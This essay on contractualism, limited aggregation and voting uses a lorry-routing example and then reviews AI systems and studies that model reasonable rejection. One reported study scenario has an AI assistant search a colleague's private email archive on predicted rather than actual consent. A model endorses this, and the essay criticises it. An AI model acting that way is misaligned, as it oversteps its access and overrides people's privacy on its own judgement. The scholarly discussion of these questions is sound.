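Many people think that numbers matter in some conflicts and not in others. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) observes that they would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden before saving one person from death, but would save one person from death before saving any number of people from a very minor harm. He defends Aggregate Relevant Claims, a form of limited aggregation that fits both judgements.

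Under this principle, the strength of a person's claim depends on how much she stands to gain and how badly off she would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim on the other side. The decision-maker then adds up the claims that count on each side and satisfies those on the side with the larger total.

It is hard to say what "strong enough" means. Voorhoeve (2015) asks in *Why One Should Count Only Claims with Which One Can Sympathize* what a person could permissibly do if the choice were theirs. Suppose a man can use his own resources either to save himself from paraplegia or to cure a stranger's fatal illness. Helping the stranger would be admirable, but Voorhoeve thinks he may put himself first, so paraplegia counts against death. If he could spare himself only a headache, he would have to save the stranger, so no number of headaches can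 outweigh a death.

Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a philosophers' mailing list. Of the respondents, 63.9 per cent thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh one death but that headaches never could, and another 31.2 per cent thought that no number of either could. About 95 per cent therefore denied that headaches could outweigh a death. This is some evidence against Bertram's doubts, though death is much worse than an hour of electric shocks. Voorhoeve accepts that the sample was not representative and that people interested in the question were probably more likely to answer.

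To apply his test to the lorries, suppose one of the woman's neighbours could pay to stop either the lorry that wakes him one night a week or the lorries that wake a stranger six nights a week. He could probably choose his own sleep without doing wrong, especially if the noise would continue for years. If so, being woken one night a week counts against the woman's claim. With four neighbours, their claims add up to four nights against her six, so she wins even before the council gives her extra weight for being worse off. With 9,999 neighbours, she loses. If B's lorries only made a faint rumble that woke nobody, the neighbour could hardly put his own comfort first, and she would win in both towns.

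Joe Horton argues that limited aggregation also faces a "fatal dilemma" when people join both sides of a conflict. According to Hart's summary in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, some of these views imply that a losing group can overtake the winning group even though the winners gained more new members with stronger claims. Others imply that two groups that each lose separately can win when they combine, even though the two winning groups have also combined. Hart denies that the dilemma is fatal. A council could face this problem, since the result might depend on whether it decided two streets' routes together or one at a time.

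### Before or after the council names the road

In the example so far, the woman knows that the lorries would pass her house. The council could instead ask residents to rate the rule "send all night lorries down one road" before anyone has chosen the road. Contractualists disagree about whether the person who ends up living beside that road has a full complaint or only a complaint about having faced a small risk.

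Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) develops the second answer, known as ex ante contractualism because it judges complaints before the event. Rüger presents it with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, independently of the others. Vaccine 3 completely protects 999,000 children but does nothing for the other 1,000, whose identities the doctors know.

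On the ex post view, which judges complaints by how things turn out, the doctors should choose Vaccine 1. Some children will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2, and each of them will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. On the ex ante view, each child's complaint against Vaccine 2 is only a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death, so the doctors should choose Vaccine 2. They should not choose Vaccine 3, because 1,000 known children would face certain death.

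In his main argument, Frick considers one child at a time. If a healthy life is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to the child and Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99. Anyone who cared only about this child would choose Vaccine 2, and the same is true for every other child. The doctors could therefore tell every child, including those who later died, that they had acted in that child's best interest. Scanlon first took the ex post view, but Rüger notes that Scanlon has since changed his position and credited Frick.

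Rüger rejects the ex ante view because it can permit a killing when nobody knows who the victim will be. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes, 25 made of heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. He will either shoot the person in the ordinary box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, whom the broken glass will permanently disfigure. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. With death worth 0 and disfigurement worth 9.5 out of 10, shooting into the ordinary box gives every hostage an expected value of 9.62, against 9.52 for shooting at the rest. The ex ante view therefore permits the killing, even though the harm to each person is the same as when the boxes were transparent.

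The lorry case gives the same result. If each of *n* residents is equally likely to live beside the chosen road, each can expect 7/*n* broken nights a week under A and 1 under B, so A is better for everyone in advance whenever *n* is greater than 7. A utilitarian adding up the broken nights would also switch from B to A at that point, since A causes 7 in total and B causes *n*. So when no one knows which road will be chosen, the council can reach the utilitarian result while telling each resident that it considered only his or her own interests.

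In the town of 10,000, the expected burden of A is about one broken night every 27 years. Panellists who understood this would probably all rate the rule highly, so endorsement could reach 100 per cent. Once the council named the road, endorsement might fall to 99.99 per cent, with the woman who lives beside it rating the rule 1. On the ex ante view, the earlier ratings are good evidence that the rule is justifiable to everyone, provided people understood the odds, but on the ex post view they leave out a complaint that somebody was certain to have.

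It also matters why nobody knows which road the lorries will use. If the test were very expensive, Frick would let doctors give a vaccine without finding out which children it will fail. But if only one road in town is wide enough for lorries, an engineer could discover this in an afternoon, so the council could not reasonably cite its ignorance to the woman who lives there. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by the objective risk rather than by what people happen to know. On that view, her complaint seems to have full strength from the start, because the lorries were never going to pass anyone else's house.

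The ex ante view protects a dissenter much better if the council can identify them. In another of Frick's cases, the owners of a mine can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on reducing the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 future miners from 3 to 1 per cent. The second option would save two lives on average, but the trapped miner has the strongest individual claim, so Frick would save him. With 1,000 future miners, the average rises to 20. Frick accepts that saving the trapped miner then goes too far, and turns to principles outside contractualism.

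Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, finds both views unsatisfactory and proposes counting the harms people suffer together with the risks they have to live under. Others combine ex ante complaints with limited aggregation. Ossenkopp (2026), in *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*, criticises a version in which the right action is the one with the smallest total of relevant complaints, measured by what each person could expect beforehand.

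*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises the practical objection that the ex ante view cannot explain why society owes compensation to the people a risky practice eventually harms. If the woman beside the road had no serious complaint when the town adopted the rule, it is hard to explain why the town now owes her soundproofing. A council that asks people to rate a rule in advance should therefore state in the rule what it will do for whoever bears the burden.

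### The verdicts side by side

The table applies these views to the smaller and larger towns, and to a version of the larger one in which B's lorries can be heard but wake nobody.

| Approach | 4 against 1 | 9,999 against 1 | 9,999 against 1, B wakes nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict one-to-one comparison, road known | B | B | B |
| Scanlon's revised view | Probably B | Possibly A | Probably B |
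| Parfit's priority for the worse off | B | Probably A | Depends on the extra weight |
| Limited aggregation | B | A, if one night a week counts | B |
| Ex ante complaints, road unknown | B | A | Probably A |
| Majority vote, with everyone voting for their own sleep | A | A | A |

Every moral view in the table favours B when four people oppose one, and only the vote favours A. The philosophical dispute about numbers therefore matters less in small groups like those in DeepMind's experiments than in towns or countries. It would matter in a group of five if the burdens were closer in size. If B woke everyone three nights a week, A would wake the woman on four more nights than B but spare her neighbours a total of twelve, and several of these views would probably favour A.

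The implications of Scanlon's revised view are the hardest to determine. If the neighbours' broken nights are relevant and 9,999 of them counterbalance the woman's six, she can't reasonably reject a principle that permits A. The council may then choose A, but it is less clear that it must. One neighbour could try to reject B by citing his own broken night and arguing that everyone else's reasons reduce the burden that rejecting B would impose.

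### Losing a fair vote

A supporter of democracy can accept that the woman has the strongest complaint and still say that the council may send the lorries past her house. The town has to decide even though its residents disagree about how bad the noise is and philosophers disagree about whether numbers should count. If the town could act only on plans that nobody could reasonably reject, someone would have to decide which objections were reasonable, and people would disagree about that too. A vote gives each resident an equal say in the decision.

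Legitimacy, in this sense, is the right to make a decision that others should accept as binding. It is different from whether the decision can be justified to each person. For example, a council can have the authority to choose a route and still choose the wrong one. Politika points out that Scanlon's question is not the one Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau asked about the authority of the state.

Contractualists can also ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the voting procedure. Scanlon's Principle of Established Practices applies when people need some shared practice to avoid a result that each has strong reason not to want. If they widely accept one that is neither unfair nor unnecessarily burdensome, it is wrong not to comply with it. His examples include conventions about privacy, but local voting seems to fit too. Without an agreed way of deciding, the town might have no route at all,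 or the haulage firm might choose one. The woman could therefore reasonably reject A as a principle for routing lorries, but not the principle that the town should settle its routes by fair votes.

If she loses such a vote, she probably should not block the road with her car. But losing does not show that her objection was weak, and she can keep campaigning for B. The council can tell her that it decided fairly, but it can't truthfully say that she had no good reason to refuse or that A is the town's agreed view. Her neighbours may still owe her soundproofing, and perhaps they should have voted for B.

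Some burdens are also too serious for a vote to authorise. Few people would think a fair ballot of the viewers could entitle the television station to leave Jones on the floor. Rawls's parties likewise secure basic liberties before they consider anyone's economic gains. People can disagree about where night-time noise falls between an interrupted football match and a lost liberty, but many years of broken sleep can damage a person's health.

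The democratic reply also works only if there was a vote. The people on a panel who rate a drafted statement may not know that their ratings will decide anything, and the woman beside the road may not be on the panel. A company that adopts a rule because 90 per cent of a sample endorsed it can't claim the authority of a council whose residents could all vote and can remove it at the next election.

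### When the same people always lose

People accept a fair vote more easily when they expect to win some and lose some. If five people vote at random, each loses about 31 per cent of majority votes, and a given person's chance of losing ten in a row is roughly 1 in 110,000. So if somebody loses ten in a row, the town's votes probably divide people along a fixed line.

The woman beside the only wide road could easily be in this position. The town has already sent the lorries past her house, and next year it may vote to put a lorry park there, and later a fuel depot and a terminus for night buses. Each proposal might pass by 4 votes to 1 and add only a little to what she already puts up with.

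Even under the strict form of the restriction, contractualists can add these burdens together, because they all fall on the same person. The woman may have no strong objection to any one of the later votes, but she has a strong objection to a principle that lets the town settle every such question by simple majority, whatever it has already placed beside her house. Voting this way burdens her unnecessarily, because the town could spread the burdens, compensate her, or give more weight to residents who have already accepted their share. Proportional vetoes might help a larger minority, but they would hardly help one person in a town of 10,000.

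Losing often does not by itself give someone a grievance. A resident who wants the town to ban all motor vehicles may lose every vote for 30 years and live no worse than anyone else. He can complain if the others never listened to him, but not about a burden he doesn't bear. To tell his case from the woman's, the council needs to know how much each decision burdened the people who opposed it.

Applying the contractualist standard also requires knowing whether the same people dissented each time. Suppose 80 per cent of a group of five residents endorse each of ten statements. Each resident may have dissented twice, or one resident may have dissented all ten times.

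## Systems that weigh objections instead of counting approvals

Some researchers are designing systems that start from people's interests or objections instead of their ratings, and work out what those people could agree to or could not reasonably reject. The researchers mostly have office assistants and household robots in mind, but their methods would also apply to the night lorries.

### Approximating an ideal agreement

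Levine and colleagues call their proposal resource-rational contractualism. An AI system should aim for the agreement that everyone affected would reach if they were rational and had perfect information and unlimited time to negotiate. Nobody can compute that agreement for most real decisions, so the system should use less demanding methods that come close to it, and spend more effort when more depends on the answer.

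The methods differ in how the bargaining happens and what it is about. The table shows how each combination might look in the town.

| | People bargain | The system simulates a bargain | The system reuses an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | The residents meet and negotiate a route. | It models each resident and predicts what they would all accept. | It follows the decision in a similar town. |
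| How much each person's welfare counts | The residents agree how to weigh one person's sleep against another's. | It estimates how little each resident would think a route valued her. | It applies standard weights, such as equal weights for all. |
| A general rule | The council debates and passes a bylaw. | It imagines everyone following a proposed rule and checks the results. | It applies the existing bylaw. |

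Direct negotiation over a single case comes closest to the ideal, and applying an existing rule costs least. Levine and colleagues suggest one formula for choosing a method *m*:

$$\max_{m} \; E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m,x_m)\right]$$

Here x_m is the arrangement that the method produces, Δuᵢ is what person *i* gains from it compared with no cooperation, and C is the cost of using the method, including asking people questions. A method with a higher C is worth using if it should raise the product of the gains by more than it raises C. Somebody has to decide how much computing a given gain is worth, and the formula is sensitive to that decision. If the designer measured five residents' gains in half-nights of sleep instead of nights, the product would be 32 times as large.

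In their experiment, Levine and colleagues replaced the formula with a simple instruction telling the model to apply a rule if the case is ordinary or the stakes are low, and to simulate a bargain if the case is unusual and the stakes are at least moderate. They recommend real negotiation for new situations that involve many parties and need a definite agreement, and the town's choice is probably one of these. They leave open exactly when a system should go back to the people concerned.

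One study tested four language models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini) on 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule. In half the stories, breaking the rule would do little harm and benefit everyone. In the other half, it would do serious harm and benefit only one person. Models that followed rules used little computing but did badly on the stories where breaking the rule helped everyone. Models that simulated bargaining were almost always correct but used the most computing. Models that chose between the two methods fell in between.

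"Correct" here means that the model gave the answer Levine and colleagues had set, by working out what would benefit everyone. The experiment therefore shows that models can reason this way when instructed to, but it can't show that the answers are right.

Simulated bargaining can go wrong, as in one story where an AI assistant could save a project by searching the private email archive of Chloe, a colleague nobody can reach. The designated answer is yes, because the project would bring her a share of a bonus and two years of job security. DeepSeek R1 simulated the bargain and predicted that she would consent, but nobody had asked her. The instructions also tell the model to assume that its decision won't necessarily set a precedent. Scanlon's procedure requires the opposite assumption, because it judges a principle by how people would live if everyone accepted it. If assistants could open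 private files whenever they predicted the owner's consent, nobody could count on privacy. Chloe could object to that even if she wanted the bonus.

Levine and colleagues aim at mutual benefit, though they say that much of their account would also work with non-rejectability as the target. The choice of target can change where the lorries go. Suppose that without an agreement the drivers go wherever they like and wake all five residents three nights a week. Under Statement B, each resident wakes only one night a week and so gains two, and the product of the five gains is 32. Under Statement A, four residents gain three nights each, but the woman beside the road wakes four more nights a week than before, so she would do better to refuse it.

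A system aiming at mutual benefit also favours existing arrangements, as a unanimity rule does. If the lorries already passed only her house, such a system would keep them there unless she could pay her neighbours to share the traffic. Under Scanlon's test, she could reasonably reject A whether or not the lorries already went that way.

### Turning complaints into arguments

In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Luis Marcos-Vidal, Giulio Antonio Abbo and Tony Belpaeme try to apply Scanlon's standard directly. They use ASPIC+, a formal system in which a computer combines facts and rules into arguments and works out which survive attack by other arguments. Their example is a household AI that knows someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell that person's partner.

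A reason in this framework combines a fact, a person and a value. For example, the cigarette is sensitive information for the smoker because of privacy. Each person gives the fact a weight under each value, and a reason enters the argument only if its weight reaches that person's threshold, which is 2 throughout the example. The smoker gives the fact a weight of 3 for privacy and 2 for autonomy. The partner gives it 1 for privacy and 2 for autonomy, so the partner's privacy reason does not enter.

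The facts also determine who may use a reason. Only the person the information is about can object on privacy grounds, and only the person who would receive it can argue that knowing would help them make their own choices. The smoker therefore cannot use the autonomy reason, although it has enough weight to be considered.

Each complete argument starts from one person's reason and concludes for or against telling the partner. Arguments with opposite conclusions attack each other, and an attack succeeds unless the attacking argument has the lower weight. The smoker's argument has a weight of 3 and defeats the partner's, which has a weight of 2, so the AI keeps the secret. If the smoker had agreed to the disclosure, the privacy objection would have been cancelled and the partner's argument would have won.

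To apply the framework to the lorries, suppose the action is choosing A instead of B, and everyone weighs broken sleep from 0 to 5 with a limit of 2. The weights below are invented.

| Situation | Arguments against A | Arguments for A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The road passes a bedroom, and B is bearable | The woman beside the road: 5 | Her four neighbours: 2 each | Reject A |
| The same, with 9,999 neighbours | The woman beside the road: 5 | Her neighbours: 2 each | Reject A |
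| The road runs through empty fields, and one resident is holding out for money | None | The other four residents: 2 each | Choose A |
| The road passes a bedroom, but one lorry ruins a night as thoroughly as twenty | The woman beside the road: 5 | Her four neighbours: 5 each | None |

The system reaches different verdicts on the bedroom road and the empty road even when the residents' ratings are identical, which no scoring rule can do. The holdout has no argument because A sends no lorries past her house. The number of neighbours makes no difference, as in the strict one-to-one comparison that Parfit attacked. In the last row the opposing arguments defeat each other and the system accepts neither, whereas Scanlon would use the numbers to break the tie in favour of A.

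These results depend heavily on what the designer puts in. If the designer listed financial gain as a value and wrote a rule that lets people object to losing a payment, the holdout would have an argument, and at a weight of 3 it would defeat all four of her neighbours' arguments. Scanlon's limits on what counts as a complaint apply only if the designer builds them into the rules.

The framework also fails the resident who has always given way to her neighbours. If she gives her own sleep a weight of 1, her reason falls below the limit and the system chooses A. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues accept this in principle, since they hold that nobody can reasonably reject a principle on grounds outside their own values. Under Scanlon's test, her complaint would still count. Relying on people's own weights also encourages exaggeration. If one neighbour claimed a weight of 5, his argument and the woman's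 would defeat each other, and she would lose her protection.

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues recognise that people could manipulate their weights, and they expect designers to assign the weights or infer them from context in most practical uses. A designer who gave every bedroom beside a busy road the same weight would solve both problems, but would also have more or less decided the case before any resident spoke. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues describe the link between their weights and reasonable rejection as "informal" and call for a better account of it. They also evaluate one action at a time, so the system would not take into account that the woman beside the lorry route was about to get the lorry park too.

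The framework at least compares complaints. *Bounded Morality* (2026) reduces contractualism to a formula that scores each option by the welfare, added up over time, of whoever does worst under it. Suppose one of the neighbours is seriously ill and has a welfare of 2 under A and 1.9 under B, while the woman beside the road has 3 under A and 8 under B. The formula chooses A because its minimum is higher, even though A leaves the ill neighbour only 0.1 better off than B would and the woman 5 worse off. Even someone who gives extra weight to the worse off, as Parfit does, would be unlikely to find the neighbour's complaint stronger.

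### Whether anyone voices the objection

All these methods require people to state their objections, or someone else to guess them. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could help less powerful group members speak up.

One experiment divided 96 Korean participants into 24 groups of four, with three members of each group randomly assigned to be "seniors" and one to be a "junior". The seniors could award a bonus, and the juniors believed their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. In 20-minute text discussions, the groups considered whom to promote or which contractor to hire. Different briefings led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one.

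Every group held one discussion without AI and one with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In half the groups, the agent posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also write to the agent privately, and it would paraphrase the message and post it as its own view. The seniors did not know about this private channel.

| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays private messages |
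|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The private channel was meant to protect the juniors, but they felt less safe and more marginalised when they had it. Interviews suggest one reason is that some seniors ignored the agent's messages because an AI had written them, so juniors who knew that a message was really theirs felt ignored too. Lee and colleagues say that the channel increased participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors sent about as many messages as before, and the rise in the amount they typed was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Across the experiment, about 80 per cent of decisions followed the seniors' preference.

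Only 12 juniors used the private channel, and their dissent came from a briefing, not from any burden the decision placed on them. The result still matters for the resident who works for the haulage firm's owner, because her neighbours may find her objection easier to dismiss if a machine presents it anonymously. Lee and colleagues suggest letting the sender approve the wording of a counterargument, then asking every member to answer it before the group decides.

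An objection that someone has voiced can also be lost in a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested language models' summaries of 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI is changing people's lives. Every model represented people who considered themselves a minority less well than it did the others. A system that weighs objections should therefore work from what residents wrote, not from a summary.

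### Who decides what is reasonable

In a vote, each participant judges for herself how strong her objections are, and no official can discard her ballot because her reasons were poor. In a system that weighs objections, the designer who sets the weights or the model that estimates them makes that judgement instead, and can give a poorly reasoned objection little or no weight.

There is some evidence about how language models would judge what is reasonable. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about legal reasonableness to 26 models and 500 people. One was how many loud events a year a football field near a quiet neighbourhood should hold. About half of the people gave the amount they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the ideal amount. The models' answers broadly tracked the human ones but varied less. They also tended to favour governments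 and corporations more, and to be closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated respondents. In the lorry case, a bias like that would favour the council and the haulage firm over the woman beside the road. Patel and colleagues call these initial findings and ask for more systematic research.

Another study, *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), finds that models are better at identifying which factors matter to ordinary people's judgements than at estimating how much each one matters. This is a problem here because a model might list the right complaints about the lorries and still give them the wrong weights, and in the argumentation framework the weights settle every conflict between opposing arguments.

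A designer could leave the whole test to the model. One prompt in *OMIT the Action* (2026) instructs a model to apply Scanlon's criterion to everyone affected and choose the option whose grounds are "least reasonably rejectable overall". The word "overall" leaves the model to decide how several people's objections combine, a question on which Scanlon and Parfit disagree.

*MoReBench* (2025) tests how well models reason about moral dilemmas. It has 1,000 dilemmas with marking criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy, and a separate set of 150 scenarios that tests reasoning under five theories, including Scanlon's contractualism. When two experts independently checked models' answers against the criteria, their agreement was good (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). But they judged whether an answer contained a given point, not whose complaint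 was stronger. Good expert essays that argued for opposite conclusions also received nearly the same average score, 0.53 and 0.55, so a high score is a sign of careful reasoning, whichever conclusion an answer reaches.

The benchmark's designers concluded that models' moral reasoning was lacking and leaned towards utilitarian and Kantian thinking. A later reanalysis, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), attributes part of the poor result to the wording and coverage of the criteria, and finds that current models can weigh considerations in structured dilemmas. It warns that they may still fail in messier situations, where they have to notice for themselves what matters. Interpreting five residents' hurried comments about lorries is a situation of this kind.

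Defenders of these systems can reply that people can inspect and challenge a judgement that comes with reasons. A neighbour who lost under the argumentation framework could see that the woman's 5 had defeated his 2, and then bring evidence that a single lorry keeps him awake all night. Someone who loses a vote by 4 to 1 has nothing comparable to dispute, because voters don't have to explain themselves.

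The reply is good if the stated reasons produced the verdict. In the argumentation framework they did, because anyone with the weights and rules can repeat the calculation. A language model's explanation gives less assurance of this, and *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* leaves open whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues suggest that a language model could write the arguments for their framework, which would raise the same doubt at an earlier step.

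People also need a way to challenge the verdict. The framework gives a single verdict that the neighbour's evidence can't change afterwards, so a council would have to provide the appeal itself. Appeals help people who are willing to argue, but the resident who always gives way probably won't lodge one. A more cautious council could use the system only to find the most serious objection to each plan and show it to residents before they vote. They would still make the decision, and the woman beside the road would at least know that her neighbours had read her complaint.

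### How to test whether endorsement tracks non-rejectability

If statements with high endorsement rates were nearly always ones that nobody could reasonably reject, organisers could skip most of this work. Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no study that tested this, though one may exist in journals or elsewhere. The closest match is *Agora*, which scores a statement's quality separately from its popularity. Its quality-scoring prompt covers clarity, coherence, use of evidence, specificity and balance, but not who would bear the burden.

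A direct test would need four steps.

1. Researchers choose decisions with real and uneven burdens, draft several statements for each, and recruit people from every position that the statements would affect.
2. The participants rate each statement and then write how it would affect them, whether or not they endorse it.
3. Independent judges read these reasons alongside checked facts, such as a map of the route, without seeing any ratings. They compare the strongest complaints against each pair of statements and decide which statements someone could reasonably reject.
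4. The researchers compare the judges' verdicts with the endorsement rates.

The researchers would have to remove phrases such as "I strongly disagree" so that the judges cannot work out the votes. They should also hide how many people gave each reason, because a judge who sees the same complaint forty times may count it forty times. Since views of what is reasonable can vary with people's backgrounds, the panel should be mixed, and the researchers should report how often its members agree. If the judges often disagree about whose complaint is stronger, the study has no reliable standard to compare endorsement with.

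A single accuracy figure could be misleading. Suppose 100 statements all pass an endorsement threshold of 80 per cent, but the judges find that someone could reasonably reject 10 of them. The endorsement test matches the judges' verdicts on 90 statements but misses all 10 rejectable ones. The researchers should therefore report how many accepted statements the judges thought someone could reasonably reject, and how many statements below the threshold they thought nobody could.

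An inexpensive first test could use the critiques in the Habermas Machine's published data. Judges who hadn't seen the members' ratings could mark the critiques that describe a serious personal burden. Researchers could then check whether the members who wrote them gave the revised statement lower ratings, and how often their groups endorsed it anyway. But the members were discussing national questions such as the voting age, on which many of them had little personally at stake, and nobody asked them to compare the burdens of different policies. A test of cases like the lorries would need new participants, some of whom would have to live beside the road.
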